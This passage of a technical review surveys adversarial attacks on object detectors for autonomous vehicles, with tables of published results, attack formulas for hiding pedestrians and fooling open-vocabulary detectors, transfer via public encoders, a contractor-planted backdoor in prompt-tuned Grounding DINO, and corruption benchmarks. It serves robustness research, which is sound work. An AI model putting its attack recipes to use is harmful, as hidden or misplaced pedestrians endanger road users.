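| ZF, VOC 2007 | 58.7 | 3.6 | 58.3 |
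| ZF, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.1 | 2.0 | 60.9 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 69.1 | 5.9 | 68.7 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.1 | 3.4 | 72.0 |

For the last column, Xie and colleagues randomly reordered the rows and columns of the noise. This keeps every value, and therefore every norm, but the damage almost disappears. So the damage comes from the arrangement of the noise, and its size hardly matters at this level. Under attack, both detectors trained on the larger set scored lower than those trained on the smaller set.

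The noise was very faint. For the VGG-16 detector trained on VOC 2007, the root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.0015 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.4 brightness levels. On the same measure, noise that moved all three colour values of every pixel by 8 levels would be a change of about 13.9 levels.

The noise also worked mainly on detectors with the same backbone. Noise computed on the smaller ZF detector lowered the other ZF detector's score from 61.1 to 22.2, but lowered the score of the VGG-16 detector trained on the same data only from 69.1 to 66.0. Adding together the noise from a ZF and a VGG-16 detector worked better on detectors that had not been used to compute it. The sum lowered the score of R-FCN, another two-stage detector, from 78.1 to 67.3, while the two patterns alone lowered it only to 74.7 and 72.8.

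### TOG and the limits of a white-box score

TOG needs no proposals, so it applies to one-stage and two-stage detectors alike. At a budget of 8/255, *TOG* reports these mAP scores on PASCAL VOC:

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling as the least likely class | Universal vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 83.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 14.2 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 72.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.4 |
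| SSD, 300-pixel input | 78.1 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 31.8 |
| SSD, 512-pixel input | 79.8 | 9.9 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 46.2 |

Attacks that make objects disappear work less well on SSD than on YOLOv3, possibly because SSD has no separate objectness score and treats background as one more class. On the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, noise computed for each image brought accuracy close to zero on all 20 classes. Faster R-CNN also lost most of its accuracy under TOG in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues.

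These figures hold only for the exact detector that the attacker used. Winter and colleagues took TOG noise computed on one implementation of YOLOv3 and tested it on another. The untargeted attack lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the original implementation, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other. The vanishing attack lowered mAP to 17.2 on the original and 66.9 on the other. The 17.2 is well above the 0.3 in the table, perhaps because the test behind the table resized or saved the images differently.

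### FGSM and PGD on ApolloScape

Driving datasets are a better guide for a vehicle than PASCAL VOC, which includes objects such as sofas that street scenes lack. *Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD to Faster R-CNN on ApolloScape, a set of high-resolution street images. PGD severely reduced accuracy and raised the rate of false detections. FGSM had a smaller effect but also reduced performance in critical categories.

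Zhou and colleagues found the same order on COCO, at equal budgets. PGD tends to produce extra false detections like those on ApolloScape when it maximises a detector's full loss, so the ApolloScape results are better evidence that noise can create phantom obstacles than that it can hide a pedestrian.

### Are people harder to hide than stop signs?

Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone one object class at a time, using COCO images of people, cars, trucks, traffic lights and stop signs. For each class, they fitted one universal perturbation to at most 500 images, changing each pixel value by no more than 10 (presumably on the 0-to-255 scale). They optimised the perturbation to minimise the summed confidence of that class's detections. They kept only images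 in which the detector had found at least one object of the class before the attack, so an object it would have missed anyway did not count as a success.

They used two scores. The image-level score is the share of images in which the detector still finds something with a confidence above 0.7. The instance-level score is the average number of such detections per image. Both are called a "blind degree", confusingly, since a high value means that the detector can still see. Teli and Oh ranked the classes on each score, once as they allowed larger noise and once as they optimised for longer:

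| Resilience | Larger noise, both scores | Longer optimisation, image-level | Longer optimisation, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | person | person | person |
| | car | stop sign | car |
| | traffic light | car | traffic light |
| | truck | traffic light | stop sign |
| Least | stop sign | truck | truck |

Teli and Oh prefer the ranking by noise size, because size determines whether a human would notice the attack. The person class ranks first in every column, which is somewhat reassuring, but the stop sign moves between second place and last, so the rest of the order depends heavily on the measure.

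Frequency in the training data may explain much of it. COCO has 64,115 training samples for person, 12,251 for car, 6,127 for truck, 4,139 for traffic light and 1,734 for stop sign. The first ranking has the same order, except that truck and traffic light are swapped. With five classes, agreement this close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A detector trained on more examples of people may well recognise them more firmly, particularly here, since Teli and Oh tested it on the images it was trained on.

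But common classes also tend to appear in groups, and both scores make groups look more resilient. Suppose the noise removes each detection with probability 0.8, whatever the class. An image with one stop sign then keeps its detection 20% of the time, while an image with five people keeps at least one detection 67% of the time. The average number of detections kept is 0.2 for the stop sign image and 1 for the image with five people. People would look far more resilient than stop signs, although each person is as easy to remove as each stop sign. Neither score requires a detection to match a real object, so a ghost pedestrian would also count.

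Object size fits the ranking less well. Traffic lights usually look smaller than trucks in photographs, yet they rank above trucks in every column. Size could still matter within a class, because Teli and Oh do not separate large objects from small ones of the same class.

I would not conclude from this ranking that pedestrians are safe from universal noise, because even the highest-ranked class can lose many detections. The ranking is also weak evidence about noise computed for a single image, with which TOG defeated YOLOv3 on every class.

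### Which pedestrians are hard to make vanish

One person can be much harder to hide from a detector than another, even though both belong to the same class. Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker can predict this difference from the clean image. They fine-tuned YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, on BDD100K, a large set of driving images, and on EventPed, a pedestrian set with night scenes and partly hidden people. They gave the attacker full access to the detector and an L2 budget of 2.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image measures 640 by 640 pixels, this budget allows a root-mean-square change of less than half a brightness level.

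Their predictor estimates how far the image has to move before a person's score falls below the threshold. The starting point is the margin g = log s − log τ, where s is the person's score and τ the threshold. The gradient gives the steepest way down, with slope b, and a further calculation gives the curvature κ in that direction. The estimated distance is

$$r = \frac{2g}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa g}}$$

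In an invented example, the threshold is 0.25, the slope is 2 and there is no curvature. A person detected with a score of 0.90 has a margin of 1.28, and the detection is lost at a distance of 0.64. For a person with a score of 0.30, the margin is 0.18 and the distance is 0.09. With a curvature of 1, the slope flattens as the score falls, which increases the first person's distance to 0.80. The estimate for the whole image is the smallest distance for any person in it, here about 0.09.

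Xu and colleagues then ran each attack for up to 500 steps and recorded when it first succeeded. The attacks took only a few steps on the easiest images and more than a hundred on the hardest. For PGD, the predicted order of difficulty closely matched the actual order, with a rank correlation of 0.975 on BDD100K and 0.922 on EventPed. The correlations for TOG were lower, at 0.607 and 0.701, as expected given that its objective depends on many boxes at once. Largely the same images were hard for both attacks. On BDD100K, 71% of the hardest fifth of images for PGD were also in the hardest fifth for TOG, compared with 20% expected by chance.

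An attacker can use this to give harder images more steps. Doing so raised PGD's success rate on BDD100K by 5.8 percentage points compared with assigning the same step counts at random. It also matched the success rate of a fixed number of steps while using about 11 fewer steps per image. The gains on EventPed were much smaller.

An attack on an image counts as successful here if at least one person disappears. Teli and Oh's image-level score is nearly the opposite, since it counts the detector as blinded only if no detections survive. With five people and a removal probability of 0.8 each, the same noise would succeed on more than 99.9% of images by the first standard and 33% by Teli and Oh's. The first person to disappear may also be a distant figure that the detector barely found before the attack. Neither study measures how hard it is to hide a person in the vehicle's path, which would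 be more useful to know for driving.

### A common test for recent attacks

Winter and colleagues found earlier results almost impossible to compare, in large part because success is defined differently for each attack. An EBAD attack succeeds on an image if the detector gives the target object the attacker's chosen label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Another attack, ASC, uses an IoU cut-off of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that changes with the detector. Even attacks tested on the same dataset may use different parts of it.

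Winter and colleagues therefore ran four attacks under the same conditions. All the detectors were trained on COCO and tested on the VOC 2007 test images with an IoU cut-off of 0.5. Besides mAP, they report AP<sub>loc</sub>, which measures how well the detector locates objects, and CSR, which measures how well it classifies them. CAA and EBAD are designed to make the detector mislabel objects, and OSFD is designed to cause errors of any kind. PhantomSponges is a universal perturbation designed to add false objects while preserving the real ones.

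Winter and colleagues give the results as relative drops. Converted into remaining scores, those for Faster R-CNN are:

| Attack | mAP | AP<sub>loc</sub> | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 82.7 | 89.8 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 3.4 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 26.1 | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| OSFD | 3.4 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| PhantomSponges | 65.7 | 73.3 | 80.8 |

CAA and OSFD leave the detector with the same mAP but cause different failures. Under CAA, it still places a fair number of boxes correctly but gets most of the classes wrong, so a vehicle would often detect that something was there. Under OSFD, the localisation score is close to zero, which could mean missed objects, false boxes or both. The benchmark covers missed objects, the failure that matters most on the road, least directly. It doesn't report recall for pedestrians, and it includes no attack designed purely to make objects vanish, because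 Winter and colleagues found no recent one with available code.

The attacks also differ in visibility, and a smaller ε does not always mean a less visible change. OSFD changes no value by more than 7 levels, the smallest maximum in the test. But it scores 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference based on neural-network features, while EBAD, with a limit of 10 levels, scores 0.11. Winter and colleagues judged changes below about 0.2 hard to see and changes above 0.3 visible. CAA at ε = 30 scores 0.31, so its result in the table comes with visible artefacts.

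None of the three image-specific attacks is fast enough for live video. On a TITAN RTX graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. PhantomSponges needs no computation per image, but it did much less damage.

### Weak transfer to transformer detectors

The finding of Winter and colleagues that attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors is broader than their figures support. The next table gives the mAP that remains after OSFD, by the detector on which the attacker computed the noise:

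| Target | Backbone | Clean | Noise from YOLOv3 | Noise from Faster R-CNN | Noise from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79.3 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 80.3 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet (convolutional) | 87.5 | 13.7 | 26.1 | 20.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | 86.9 | 12.6 | 19.5 | 0.5 |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | 89.6 | 65.1 | 75.8 | 53.6 |

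Faster R-CNN is almost as vulnerable to noise computed on YOLOv3 as to noise computed on its own weights, so an attacker who knows nothing about it could reduce its score to 7.4. DETR finds objects with a transformer but extracts features with the same kind of backbone as Faster R-CNN, and it is no more robust. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone also loses most of its score to noise from convolutional detectors.

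Only DINO holds up well. It combines a transformer backbone with a transformer detection stage, but it also has the largest backbone of its family tested here and the best clean score, so it is unclear from the benchmark which of these protects it. Newer convolutional detectors also resist some attacks. For example, CAA at ε = 30 lowered YOLOX's score only from 87.5 to 78.2.

The choice of substitute also matters. Winter and colleagues write that DINO's largest drop was 27.3%, but their results include a drop of 40.2% for noise computed on Mask R-CNN, the only substitute with a backbone from the same family as DINO's. This fits Xie and colleagues' 2017 finding that DAG noise transferred well between detectors with the same backbone and badly between others. Noise computed on a substitute more similar to DINO might cause an even larger drop.

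Weak transfer doesn't show that a model can resist an attacker who has its weights. This benchmark included no noise computed on DINO itself. Transformer models failed when researchers attacked them directly. OSFD left Mask R-CNN with an mAP of 0.5, and AFOG, with changes of up to 30 levels, left DETR at 13.2. Results with visible patches don't clearly favour transformers either. *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors* (Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues, 2026) found that, under patches, the transformer RT-DETR was slightly more accurate than YOLO11 but made 406 misclassifications, compared with 123 for YOLO11.

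However, resizing the attacked images weakened AFOG's effect. AFOG shrinks or enlarges each image before computing the noise, and when Winter and colleagues restored the original dimensions, DETR's mAP recovered to 66.6. An attacker who can insert noise only before the vehicle's software resizes the camera image would have to account for the resizing when optimising the noise.

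## What the attacks do to open-vocabulary detectors

An attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian from OWL-ViT, YOLO-World or Grounding DINO has to add noise that disrupts the match between an image region and a text prompt. The detector's operator chooses the prompt's wording, which the attacker may not know.

### Turning a region away from "pedestrian"

OWL-ViT's score is p = σ(a⟨r, t⟩ + b), and noise can change only the region embedding r, not the prompt embedding t. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attack YOLO-World and Grounding DINO by minimising this kind of similarity. They optimise a visible patch, but the same objective works for faint noise:

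$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_k\ \langle r_k(x+\delta),\ t\rangle$$

Here k indexes the candidate regions, and t is the embedding of "person". Taking the maximum deals with duplicate candidates, because once the noise has weakened the best match, another candidate over the same pedestrian becomes the maximum and the search then works on that one.

A small movement of r can be enough to remove a detection. The earlier example used a = 20 and b = −5. If both vectors have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. The clean pedestrian's inner product of 0.30 then corresponds to an angle of 72.5 degrees, and a confidence threshold of 0.5 corresponds to an inner product of 0.25, or 75.5 degrees. Noise that turns r by 3 degrees directly away from "pedestrian" therefore removes the detection. At a threshold of 0.3, which Liang and colleagues use for open-vocabulary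 detectors, the noise has to turn r by 5.5 degrees.

The gradient of the inner product with respect to the image is Jᵀt, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of r with respect to every colour value. PGD can use this gradient without modification.

OWL-ViT scores each prompt independently, so an attacker can hide an object by lowering its region's similarity to the correct prompt, without making the region look like anything else. Mislabelling the object is harder because the noise must also raise the region's similarity to another prompt on the user's list, such as "pole".

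In Grounding DINO, noise can also change the text features. It could also push the pedestrian's tokens out of the 900 that the model selects, much as RAP pushes proposals out of Faster R-CNN's top 300.

### Rewording the prompt

Suppose an attacker computes noise against "pedestrian", but the vehicle's prompt is "person". The new prompt has its own embedding t′. If the noise changes r by Δ, the similarity to the new prompt changes by ⟨Δ, t′⟩. In the simplest case, Δ points directly away from t. The drop for the new prompt is then the original drop multiplied by the cosine between the two prompts. With invented cosines and a clean similarity of 0.30 for every prompt:

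| Prompt | Cosine with "pedestrian" | Similarity with noise | Score p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pedestrian" | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| "person" | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| "someone crossing" | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the noise still works for "person" but fails for "someone crossing". Real noise also moves r in other directions, so the pattern will be less regular, but close synonyms should give little protection. An attacker who doesn't know the wording can minimise the summed similarity to several likely phrasings.

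Liang and colleagues tested rewording on small vision-language models, which write box coordinates as text, and not on open-vocabulary detectors. They optimised one patch per model with one prompt, then changed the prompt and kept the patch. Their measure is the share of people that a model loses because of the patch, counting only people it still found with a plain grey square in the same place:

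| Model | Original prompt | Three reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 39.2% to 57.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 28.0% to 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 17.1% to 17.9% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 19.7% to 42.7% |

Rewording the prompt helped InternVL3 but made MiniCPM-V much worse. For PaliGemma, changing "people" to "pedestrians" slightly increased the failure rate, while "persons" gave the lowest rate. One rewording cut the failure rate of a fifth model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, from 14.3% to 1.6%. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, so an operator would need to test a new wording before relying on it.

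Some evidence suggests that longer prompts help models resist attacks. *VIP* (2025), which uses noise to hide objects from models that answer questions about images, cites an earlier finding that such models are more resilient when the text gives more context. A vehicle would gain little from this if its prompts stayed as short as "car" and "pedestrian".

### Public encoders as substitutes

An attacker can corrupt r without using the prompt or any other text. This requires only an image encoder, and some of the best-known encoders are public. For example, anyone can download the weights of CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

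*VEAttack* (2025) computes noise using the vision encoder alone, with a budget of only 2/255 and 100 steps. One of its tests attacks ReCLIP, which uses CLIP to find the object that a phrase describes. On the validation images of RefCOCO, a benchmark for this task, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 27.1%. It fell from 49.0% to 23.1% on the test set for people and from 53.9% to 32.1% on the test set for other objects, relative losses of 53% and 40%. People were easier to attack than other objects, the reverse of Teli and Oh's ranking for Faster R-CNN. But the tasks differ, since ReCLIP has to pick out one person among several, and noise can make it choose the wrong person without hiding anyone.

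Noise optimised on a public encoder can also affect larger systems. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) optimises noise on a CLIP encoder to attack large vision-language models, and concentrates it on regions that matter to the encoder's output. The rank correlation between the noise's effect and each region's importance was 0.60, compared with 0.05 for an earlier attack. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports damage to image captioning and classification with noise at 8/255.

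CLIP's image encoder is a less convenient substitute for the three detectors than these results suggest. OWL-ViT starts from pre-trained image and text encoders of this kind, but detection training changes both, and noise optimised on CLIP would have to remain effective after that change. YOLO-World extracts image features with a convolutional network and Grounding DINO uses a Swin transformer, so for these two the noise would have to transfer to a different architecture.

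The attacker may not need a substitute, because developers have released weights for all three detectors. A manufacturer that uses one of them unchanged gives every attacker white-box access. If the manufacturer fine-tunes the detector on its own driving images, the attacker can use the public version as a substitute that shares the target's architecture and most of its training.

### The adversarial test by Chhipa and colleagues

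Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, compared all three detectors under what they call an adversarial condition, but the images contain no bounded noise. They come from COCO-DC, a set of 1,127 COCO photographs with a clear separation between objects and background. Its adversarial subset replaces the backgrounds with ones crafted to make detection fail. The mAP scores, averaged over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, were:

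| Detector | Original background | Adversarial background | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 42.5 | 22.8 | 46% |
| YOLO-World | 49.8 | 24.6 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 40.4 | 34.7 | 14% |

The drops in performance show that these detectors depend heavily on an object's surroundings, but replacing the background is a far more visible change than shifting pixel values by 8 levels.

Grounding DINO's lead may be smaller than it looks, because its score on the original images is oddly low. It scored higher than that on COCO-DC's other three sets of altered backgrounds, reaching 44.4 on the best of them. Measured from 44.4, its loss is 22%, still the smallest of the three detectors.

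Chhipa and colleagues also made the task easier than detection in driving by prompting the detectors, for each image, only with the categories present in it. A detector prompted only with "person" cannot mislabel a person as a traffic light. A vehicle's detector has to search for every type of road user in every frame, so confusion between classes could add to the losses. Chhipa and colleagues give no separate scores for people or vehicles.

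### Faint noise on detection transformers

Grounding DINO extends DINO, the detector that resisted transferred noise in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues. Two studies have since attacked DINO and related detectors with full access to their weights.

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced AFOG, which adds a learned map A to PGD:

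$$x^{k} = \Pi\big(x + A^{k}\odot P^{k}\big)$$

P is the noise, and ⊙ multiplies each of its values by the matching value in the map A. A starts as 1 everywhere, and each step updates both P and A using the gradient. For example, a noise value of 6 becomes 3 where A is 0.5. Where A is 1.5, it becomes 9, and the projection cuts it back to 8 if the budget is 8 levels. Adding the map improved the attack by 15% on average, so ordinary PGD accounts for most of the attack's effect.

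Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, ignore the detector's output during the search and attack its attention weights. In a transformer's encoder, each image token collects information from other tokens, and the attention weights set how much it takes from each. For the tokens inside detected boxes, the attack pushes the raw attention scores z towards a corrupted target z*, by minimising the mean squared difference:

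$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(z_s(x+\delta)-z_s^{*}\big)^2$$

S is the number of tokens, and the attack averages this quantity over all the selected tokens and attention heads. Suppose a token on a pedestrian has raw scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for four tokens, which a softmax turns into weights of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. One target, dispersion, sets all the scores to zero, so every weight becomes 0.25 and the token receives an equal average of all four. Another target, re-ranking, reverses the order of the scores to 0, 2, 3 and 3, so the most useful token gets a weight of only 0.02.

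Both studies used COCO, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. Some of their mAP scores, again averaged over cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, are:

| Detector | Parameters | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 40 million | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 48 million | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217 million | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
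| DINO, EVA | 1,037 million | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| DETA | 219 million | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | not tested |

The score of DINO with a Swin-L backbone fell further, to 1.4, when the attack targeted re-ranking. Random noise with the same budget left the score at 56.2. An attacker with DINO's weights can therefore defeat it too.

The vanishing version of AFOG uses an empty label list, as TOG does. It reduced scores to between 0.9 and 5.1 on all twelve transformers that Yahn and colleagues tested. Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack only with the standard version of AFOG. The vanishing version did more damage than dispersion on all six DINO models that both studies tested, although re-ranking did even more on Swin-L.

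This weakens their argument that the vulnerability lies in the attention weights themselves. Their noise also passes through the backbone before it reaches the attention layers, so it may corrupt the image features as well. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

Noise transferred fairly well between DETR and DINO when both had a ResNet-50 backbone. Noise from DETR lowered DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.2, and noise from DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1 to 12.4. Jayasundara and colleagues also cite *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024), which found that noise transfers easily among DETR variants but much less easily to Faster R-CNN. A public detection transformer might therefore be a reasonable substitute for Grounding DINO, but neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues tested this.

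Again, the mAP scores don't show whether a detector still finds a particular person. Yahn and colleagues found that AFOG most often failed on DETR because the model still detected the central subject of the photograph, such as a person. In one failed case, the learned map concentrated on a distant person at the edge of the image and produced many false detections there. A pedestrian who appears large directly ahead of a vehicle may resemble these central subjects more than they resemble the small background figures. However, Yahn and colleagues examined failures of the standard attack after ten steps, and an attacker could use more steps or target one person.

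Researchers have also attacked these models with visible patches. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam et al. (2025) use one patch to redirect a transformer's attention to a second patch, which contains the adversarial pattern. The attack reduced AP to zero on COCO and detection accuracy to zero on Wildtrack, a set of pedestrian images from several fixed cameras.

### Patches aimed at the word "person"

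The experiment by Liang and colleagues is the most direct test of the similarity attack on open-vocabulary detectors, and it includes driving images. They trained one square patch per detector on 1,324 ordinary photographs, each showing exactly one person. They then pasted it digitally onto the person in 331 further photographs and in 999 street images from the Waymo Open Dataset, which Waymo recorded from moving vehicles. The side of the patch was half the shorter side of the person's box. The table gives the share of people lost because of the patch, with the grey-square control described above:

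| Detector | Type | Ordinary photographs | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | fixed-class | 78.3% | 86.1% |
| YOLO26s | fixed-class | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| RT-DETRv2 | fixed-class | 61.9% | 80.4% |
| YOLO-World | open-vocabulary | 18.2% | 25.3% |
| Grounding DINO, smaller | open-vocabulary | 63.6% | 62.1% |
| Grounding DINO, larger | open-vocabulary | 54.9% | 40.2% |

YOLO-World withstood the attacks much better than the other detectors, while Grounding DINO was roughly as vulnerable as the fixed-class detectors. Part of YOLO-World's advantage over the fixed-class detectors may come from its lower confidence threshold, which makes a detection harder to remove. The threshold was 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors and 0.5 for the others. This cannot explain the gap between YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, because both had the same threshold.

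On the Waymo images, Grounding DINO usually still produced a "person" box, but in the wrong place. For the larger model, the 40.2% consists of 1.4% with no box, 18.0% with a box around the patch, and 20.9% with a box elsewhere. A box around the patch can mislead software that estimates distance from an object's apparent size. If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the patch is 20 pixels high, so software that relied on height would place the pedestrian at five times the true distance.

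Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than a missing one, because a system can detect an empty output. In their test, an empty output does indicate a failure, since every image contains a person. On the road, it is also the correct output for an empty street, so it doesn't warn the vehicle that the detector has failed. A misplaced "person" box might at least make the vehicle slow down.

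The Waymo results also come from patches trained on ordinary photographs. An attacker who trained them on street scenes might do better.

### Does large-scale pre-training help?

Almost none of this evidence comes from driving. Chhipa et al., Yahn et al. and Jayasundara et al. all used COCO photographs and did not report results for people or vehicles separately. The test on 999 Waymo images is an exception, but it used patches, so it gives little indication of how much faint noise a detector can withstand.

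Given that limitation, the case for pre-training rests mainly on how the detectors perform in unusual scenes. Grounding DINO lost little accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Without a patch, the larger model found 90.7% of the Waymo pedestrians, against 74.5% for YOLO11s. Training on a wide range of images and descriptions could plausibly explain both results, though the detectors also differ in size and architecture.

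The benefit does not carry over reliably to optimised attacks. YOLO-World lost the most accuracy to altered backgrounds but withstood the patches best, while Grounding DINO did the opposite. EVA, an extensively pre-trained vision model with over a billion parameters, kept more accuracy than most detectors under standard AFOG, but kept only 4.1 points under the vanishing version. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found that Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy to PGD than LLaVA did, although its clean accuracy was lower. High accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of robustness under attack.

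Public weights help attackers, but many fixed-class detectors also use public backbones. The text input is a new route only if an attacker can influence the prompt, and a fixed list of road users in the vehicle can close that route. The opposite claim, that pre-training only widens the attack surface, is therefore too strong. Its strongest support is the way companies adapt these models to their own data.

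Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, describe an attack that requires no search for adversarial noise once the vehicle is on the road. In their scenario, a company hires a contractor to adapt Grounding DINO by prompt tuning, which trains a few added vectors in the image and text branches and leaves the original weights unchanged. A dishonest contractor can train these vectors so that a small sticker makes the detector miss an object or assign it the wrong class. For example, a sticker on an ambulance makes the detector report an ordinary vehicle. Without the sticker, the adapted model performed better than the original on the type of data the company uses, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

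## What general perturbations do to detection

General perturbations arise inside the camera, on its lens, or in the air between the lens and the scene. Researchers mostly study them by applying a formula to clean images. The labels then stay valid, and any loss of accuracy must come from the perturbation.

### Noise, blur, compression and exposure

Some of the noise in a camera image is shot noise, which arises because photons reach each pixel at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one frame to the next. For a bright pixel with 10,000 photons, that is 100, or 1%. A pixel on a dark coat at night might collect 25 photons and vary by 5, or 20%. The electronics add read noise when they convert the collected charge into a number. Read noise doesn't depend on the light, so it also does the most harm in dark areas.

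Most simulations stand in for both with additive Gaussian noise:

$$I' = I + G(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here, I is the clean value, I′ is the noisy value, and G is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every value. *Evaluating the Performance of Open-Vocabulary Object Detection in Low-quality Image* (Wu, 2025) uses five settings of σ from 10 to 50. Even at σ = 10, about 42% of the values change by more than 8 intensity levels, the maximum change allowed in many adversarial attacks. The formula gives noise of the same strength in bright and dark areas, whereas real noise varies with brightness.

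Motion blur appears when the image moves across the sensor during the exposure. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 20 milliseconds, a pedestrian 15 metres away who crosses at 1.5 metres per second smears over 2 pixels. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second, the whole scene smears over about 10 pixels. Defocus blur occurs when the lens focuses at the wrong distance. Simulations average pixels along a line for motion blur and over a disc for defocus. Wu roughly approximates both by averaging over a square of 4 to 12 pixels a side. The largest square is about as wide as a pedestrian 32 pixels tall, so it mixes the whole width of the body with the background.

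JPEG compression splits the image into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Coarser rounding saves more space, and fine detail disappears first.

For exposure, Wu uses gamma correction:

$$I' = 255\left(\frac{I}{255}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

A dark coat with a pixel value of 60 drops to 7 with γ = 0.4 and rises to 124 with γ = 2. Gamma correction keeps darker pixels darker than brighter ones, except where rounding makes them equal. In a badly overexposed camera image, by contrast, every bright area has the value 255, and no later processing can recover the lost detail.

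### Fog, rain, snow and dirt on the lens

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own. The standard model is

$$I(x) = J(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\left(1-e^{-\beta d(x)}\right)$$

where J is the clear image, d the distance to whatever pixel x shows, A the brightness of the fog, and β its density. Take a dark coat with a brightness of 60 in front of a wall with a brightness of 120, at β = 0.02 per metre. At a distance of 10 metres, 49 of the 60 levels of contrast remain. At 50 metres, 22 remain. Contrast falls to 5% at a distance of about 3/β, here 150 metres.

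Simulating fog that thickens with distance requires the distance at every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not supply. Simpler filters lower the contrast and colour of the whole image, so a pedestrian 10 metres away fades as much as one 100 metres away. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) describes its fog filter this way. The paper's literature review found 38 kinds of perturbation, from sensor noise to zigzag lines.

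Rain and snow filters draw streaks or flakes over a clear photograph. Real rain also wets the road, which then reflects headlights, and real snow covers kerbs and parked cars. Dirt is so close to the lens that it appears out of focus, and it obscures the same part of every frame until someone cleans it off. The nearest equivalents to dirt in the catalogue by Lambertenghi and colleagues are black splatters at random places and a frosted-glass effect.

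The camera also adjusts to conditions. At dusk it uses a longer exposure and amplifies the signal, so darkness, blur and noise occur together, but benchmarks usually apply one perturbation at a time.

### The 2019 benchmark and its severity levels

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, began the practice of testing detectors on a fixed list of such corruptions. They adapted 15 corruptions that other researchers had designed for image classifiers, covering noise, blur, weather (but not rain) and digital effects. Each corruption has five severity levels, giving 75 degraded versions of every test image. Developers are supposed not to train on any of the 15, so that the test measures how well a detector handles conditions that were not in its training data.

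The benchmark averages the detector's score P over all 15 corruptions (c) and five levels (s), then divides by the clean score:

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s},\qquad \mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The relative loss is 1 − rPC. These are the results for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | Relative loss |
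|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 40% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 67% |

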